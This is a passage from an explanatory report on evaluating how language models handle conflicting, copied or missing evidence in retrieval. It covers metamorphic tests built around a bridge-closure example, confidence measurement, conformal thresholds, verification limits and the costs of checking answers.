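| Note that both travel pages copied one feed | 83% | 33% |
| Same note, plus a third copy of the feed | 83% | 25% |
| Note that the travel pages gathered their data separately | 54% | 33% |

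The source-counting model's answer changes in the right direction for the twin and the missing notice, and correctly stays the same when the order changes. A tester who built only those versions would pass the model, even though its answer to the haulier is that the bridge is open when it is probably closed. The notes about origins reveal the flaw because they change how much weight the pages deserve without changing the number of pages. The third copy also reveals it, because the model lowers its estimate of the chance of closure even though the copy adds no new information.

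A model that always follows the authority fails differently. It treats closure as certain whenever the notice is present, so neither note changes its confidence. Testers therefore need to record confidence as well as the answer. They also need to test evidence that should lower confidence as well as evidence that should raise it, since a model that starts at 99% has almost no room to become more certain.

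Tests can also change the dates and names attached to the evidence. If the notice dates from March and the travel pages from July, the chance of closure should fall, by an amount that depends on how long closures usually last. If the notice's text comes instead from an anonymous forum post that is right 60% of the time, its weight drops from 19:1 to 3:2, and the chance of closure falls to 20%. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) similarly varied the strength of evidence, using 318 pairs of medical cases in which misleading evidence favoured a wrong diagnosis more or less strongly.

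Edits can have side effects. Removing the notice also shortens the prompt. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) found that splitting or merging records with the same content can change how much weight a model gives them. A tester can replace the notice with an unrelated document of the same length. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) includes a comparable control, which replaces hidden fields with a statement that they are not specified instead of deleting them.

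### Why the tester doesn't need the answer

A tester can run these tests without knowing whether the bridge is open. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and use it when they can't easily determine a program's correct output but know how two outputs should relate. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 40° can still check that a program gives the same sine for 40° and 140°.

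The copying note works because of simple algebra. Suppose each travel page favours "open" by L to 1, the notice favours "closed" by N to 1, and the starting odds of closure are S. Then the odds of closure are

S × N / L² if the pages are independent, and S × N / L if they copied one feed.

The second figure is L times the first. So if L is above 1, meaning that a travel page is better than a coin toss, learning that the pages are copies must raise the chance of closure, whatever S and N are.

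In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) applied metamorphic testing to systems that retrieve documents. They took 300 questions from each of five datasets and made 11 kinds of change, some to the stored documents and some to text already retrieved. Across 28,500 tests, a system based on GPT-5-mini broke the expected relation 4.9% to 10.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and the stage. Typos and filler did little harm. Injected contradictions caused the most failures in every dataset, at rates from 11.5% to 27.6%.

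The expected direction of change is also hardest to define for contradictions. In one test, the researchers injected a claim that contradicted the system's answer about a yoga studio's new classes. The system kept its answer, which they counted as a fault because it had ignored the new evidence. In another, a stronger model adopted an injected claim about an app, and they said the fault persisted because the answer was now false. Yet their scoring rule accepts any answer that clearly reflects the injected text or acknowledges the conflict. Neither the model nor the tester can determine how much an injected claim should count without knowing where it came from.

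The order test also misses answers that are consistently wrong. An assistant that answers "open" to every version of the bridge question passes, even if the bridge is closed. Kim and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only questions the system had first answered correctly, so an unwanted change usually meant an error. This selection also helps explain why their verdicts matched the answer key so well, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00, while the best of four standard single-answer measures reached 0.57. On live questions the first answer may be wrong, so a change may be an improvement.

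People don't always agree on the direction in which an edit should change the answer. *EviDial* (2026), which tests predictions of depression from interviews, edits the evidence by deleting it, adding a later retraction or attributing a statement to someone else. Human raters identified the intended result for 80% to 92% of the edits they checked, depending on the type of failure. A tester should drop edits that careful readers interpret differently.

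### What changing the sources has revealed

The simplest test is to reverse the order of the documents, which can change many of a model's answers. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Reversing the order of the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second. The models were small (4 to 14 billion parameters), and the format did not let them report that the pages disagreed.

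Han and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probabilities that the models computed for "yes" and "no". Adding the wrong page to the right one lowered average confidence, as it should, but by only 5 to 6 percentage points, even though the two pages flatly contradicted each other. *CUE-R* (2026) found a similar problem after removing the passage a question depended on. Its measure of error in the models' confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.64. Duplicating the passage left accuracy unchanged.

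Results vary more when models are told that reports are copied. In the reprint experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three identical reports, but only 1% when a table listed the same wire story as the source of all three. The table included no instruction, so the model could use this information without being told to. The same table lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 100% to 49% and hardly affected phi4, which stayed at 88%. Source counting isn't universal, though, since most models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* strongly discounted exact repeats.

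A model can change its answers in the right direction but by too much, and a test that checks only the direction will miss this. Three reprints of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, so a model should accept claims at about the same rate in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, but none when a note said that three reports were reprints. The gap was much smaller when the model could answer "unsure", with 11% accepted after one report and none with the note.

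A model can also recognise that sources share an origin but fail to allow for it when weighing the evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a medical claim, such as that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, with a report of one trial. When asked which of two further papers came from a new trial, the model was right in all ten calls on each of three topics. In separate calls where it had to combine the evidence, it marked a later paper from the old trial as independent support all five times on each topic. On each of two later topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four calls in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. Five topics are few, but the contrast is clear enough that testers shouldn't rely on asking a model whether it noticed that papers share a trial.

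Sources can also be partly dependent. Two travel pages might use the same feed but each correct some of the entries. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial questions for which they could calculate the right confidence exactly. Two sources each issue three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, one if they are copies, and about 1.7 and 1.3 at the two levels of dependence in between.

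The researchers then told models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule on all 744 questions, which made their answers worse, from almost exactly right to typically about 21 percentage points off (the square root of a mean squared error of 0.044). GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the rule and improved slightly. A developer who measured only whether the models followed the rule would have drawn the wrong conclusion about all three.

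### Reporting conflicts separately

A single average would hide the results of the bridge family. A useful report might read "97.4% on 1,000 items; on the 25 conflicts, 23 right, interval 75% to 98%". Yang and Wang give this 95% interval for 23 out of 25, and they point out that 25 problems are too few to distinguish models that solve 22 from models that solve all 25. With 230 right out of 250, the same calculation gives 88% to 95%. The report should also include the score on the conflict-free twins, so that readers can tell whether the model gets conflicts right by warning about everything.

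The sample size should be the number of different cases. Krishna and colleagues ran each prompt five times but treated the medical topic as the unit, so 15 matching answers on three topics count as three observations. They also reported that one model, Llama, gave a valid response in only 395 of 550 calls. A score based only on valid responses could leave out the cases Llama handled worst.

Readers should also check whether the accuracy figure includes any cases where the evidence conflicts. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) tested a method for sorting passages into those that support a claim and those that refute it. They left 1,196 of their 2,000 test claims out of the accuracy score because these had evidence on both sides, so no single verdict was right. All but one of the other 804 claims were supported, so a program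 that always answered "supported" would have scored 99.9%, as they acknowledge. They also report separately how well the method found supporting and refuting evidence.

### Checking an answer before the user sees it

Better tests won't catch every failure before release, so developers can also check live answers. A second model can compare each claim in an answer with each document, as *ConflictScore*'s labeller does. In the haulier's case, this check would find that the notice contradicts the claim "open", and the assistant could show the notice beside the answer. The check could not find a notice that the search had missed, or show which source was right.

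Using more checkers may add little information. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes an experiment by Kohli in which nine models judged whether one text supported or contradicted another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges.

A developer can also remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues did this with a program that looks for near-identical text and for reports that add few new names. They inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and kept one report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the copied false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those in plain copies and 14% of those in rewrites, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. But the test for rewrites detected only 17% of real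 articles that drew on the same source, and those articles may be closer to the case of two travel pages with one feed.

Abstaining when samples disagree worked well for Pandey and colleagues on false premises, but it misses errors that all the samples share. Asking again with the documents in reverse order, or without the notice, also varies the evidence. If the assistant answers "open" with equal confidence whether or not the notice is there, it probably ignored the notice. When there are ten documents, though, removing one may rightly make no difference.

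Han and colleagues combined a model's confidence with a small program trained to predict confident errors. When the wrong page came first, accuracy on the half of the questions with the best combined scores was 10.4 points higher than on the half chosen by confidence alone. But when the program was trained on one arrangement of the evidence and tested on another, it ranked confident errors less accurately than raw confidence did (discrimination scores of 0.58 and 0.66). In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a system built to detect conflict declined 68% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 8% for plain retrieval. About a quarter of that system's refusals were mistakes.

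Unlike any of these programs, a person can obtain new evidence. One call to the highway authority could settle the haulier's question. But spending four minutes on each of 250 conflicts a day would take almost 17 hours of reviewers' time, and even experts overlook conflicts, as Gokul and colleagues' annotators did. Review is most practical when a program has already placed the opposing passages side by side and a mistake would have serious consequences.

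### What an average guarantee can hide

Developers who have a model abstain or send cases for review must choose a threshold for doing so. Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose one that guarantees an average error rate.

Suppose a developer has 99 past questions with known answers. She scores each one by subtracting the probability the assistant gave to the true answer from 1, so a higher score means a worse error. She sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold, say 0.90. For a new question, the assistant lists every answer to which it gives at least a 10% probability, since those answers score 0.90 or less. If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the list will include the true answer at least 95% of the time.

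If the assistant gives "closed" 83% and "open" 17%, it lists both, and the haulier learns there is doubt. If it gives "open" 95%, it lists only "open", even if the true answer is "closed". The guarantee allows such misses as long as they are rare overall, and they can all fall on the conflicts. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 250 of them with conflicting evidence. If the list includes the true answer for all 750 ordinary questions and for 200 of the 250 conflicts, coverage is 100% on ordinary questions and 80% on conflicts, which averages 95%. If conflicts later make up half of the questions, the average falls to 90%.

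Jenkins and Cardei apply conformal prediction to the evidence instead of the answer. Their method returns one set of passages for a claim and one against it, and guarantees that each contains at least one valid passage at a chosen rate, provided the search found one. With a 95% target for each side, both sets should contain a valid passage at least 90% of the time, and they did for 92.1% of the claims with evidence on both sides. This is useful when evidence conflicts, because a reviewer can read relevant passages from each side. The method doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, however, and when the researchers moved to a different dataset, coverage fell as much as 12.7 points below target. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, that such guarantees don't hold generally for retrieved text,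 because they assume that the mix of data stays the same, and whether it does depends on how the system retrieves the text.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) explains that a guarantee for every individual case is provably impossible without assumptions about the data, but a developer can calibrate each group separately. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that decline questions when unsure, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. With a single threshold for all groups, a moderate change in the mix of groups pushed errors over the limit in 47% of trials. With a threshold for each group, two models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on a science test, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder test, one model declined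 every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit.

Guarantees for groups need data from every group. Salem and colleagues required at least 30 past cases per group. With fewer than 29 answered cases, a developer can't be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, even if there are no errors. With one error, she needs 46 cases. To make the same claim about five groups at once, she needs 44 answered cases without an error in each group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that also handles overlapping groups. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Guarantees are weakest for rare groups. In a bound from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the possible shortfall for a group that makes up 1% of cases is 25 times as large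 as for one that makes up 25%.

The developer also has to know which live questions belong in the conflict group. If a detector finds 90% of the 250 conflicts and raises no false alarms, the other 25 are grouped with the 750 ordinary questions. A 95% guarantee for that group allows about 39 misses among its 775 questions, so the assistant could get all 25 undetected conflicts wrong and still meet the guarantee.

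### What a proof would have to specify

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Engineers use it on ordinary code, and researchers have used it to prove narrow properties of small neural networks, for example that no sufficiently small change to an image will change the label the network gives it. Large language models are far bigger than the networks these methods handle well. Even with a much faster method, someone would first have to write a specification of what to prove.

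"The order of the documents doesn't affect the answer" is a clear specification, but an assistant that always answers "open" satisfies it. "The answer's confidence matches the evidence" comes closer to what the haulier needs. Shao and colleagues could define that match exactly because they had invented the sources and knew how reliable they were and how much they depended on each other. For the bridge, nobody knows exactly how often the authority is right, so a proof that assumed 95% could be wrong if that figure was. Some conflicts may have no single right verdict to specify, as Jenkins and Cardei recognised when they scored their claims.

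Developers can more realistically prove things about the code around the model. For example, they could write a rule that the screen must show any official document that a checker labels as contradicting the answer. They could then prove that the code always follows this rule, but the proof would not cover whether the checker's labels were correct. If the checker missed 10% of contradictions, the haulier would still not see one in ten of the official notices that contradict the answer.

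### What the checks cost

The table compares the work needed to check one answer that makes five claims and draws on ten documents. It is based on one model call per comparison, although a developer could combine several comparisons in one call.

| Check | Extra model calls | Other needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with the order reversed | 1 | None |
| Draw five samples instead of one | 4 | A rule for comparing answers |
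| Ask again without each document in turn | 10 | A rule for how much the answer should change |
| Compare every claim with every document | 51 | A step to split the answer into claims |
| Apply a conformal threshold | 0 | Past cases with known answers, for each group |
| Human review | 0 | Several minutes of a trained person's time |

Reversing the order of the evidence is a useful test because it takes a single call and changed more than a tenth of the answers in every model Han and colleagues tested. It won't catch a model that chooses its answer by counting sources. There is better direct evidence for comparing claims with documents when sources conflict, but this takes 51 calls, so it makes most sense for answers that somebody will act on.

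Tests before release are cheap by comparison. Each of Kim and colleagues' tests took two or three model calls, and Shao and colleagues ran 2,976 questions on four models, presenting each question in four ways, for $99.45. Checking the results costs more. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) automatically generated and graded 72,000 tests of retrieval systems and reported 21,633 failures, but its grader's precision was 80.6%, which implies that about 4,200 of those failures were false alarms.

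### Whether developers will train to the tests

A developer can train a model on a bridge family once it exists. Some of that training would be welcome, because a model that learns to discount copied pages gives the haulier a better answer. But the model may instead learn a shortcut that passes the test. If every item with a note disclosed copying, the model could learn to discount any group of similar pages, and would then make the mistake that the count-once rule caused in Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A model that uses this shortcut will score worse if the test also includes items whose notes disclose that the pages are independent.

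Testers can also reserve some ways of revealing the same fact for hidden items. Training items might include an explicit note about the feed, while hidden items have two pages with the same odd misspelling and update time. Small differences in presentation can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when the reports were identical reprints, but accepted 36% when the reports were worded differently, even with a note describing them as rewrites of one story.

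Metamorphic tests are easier to refresh than tests with fixed answers, because a tester can generate new bridges, sources and dates every month without researching the truth about any of them. Memorising old items therefore helps a model little, though it could still learn the template. *RAG-TESTER* found substantially more failures with real PDFs than with generated documents, which is a good reason to build some test families from disagreements in live search results and keep them out of training.
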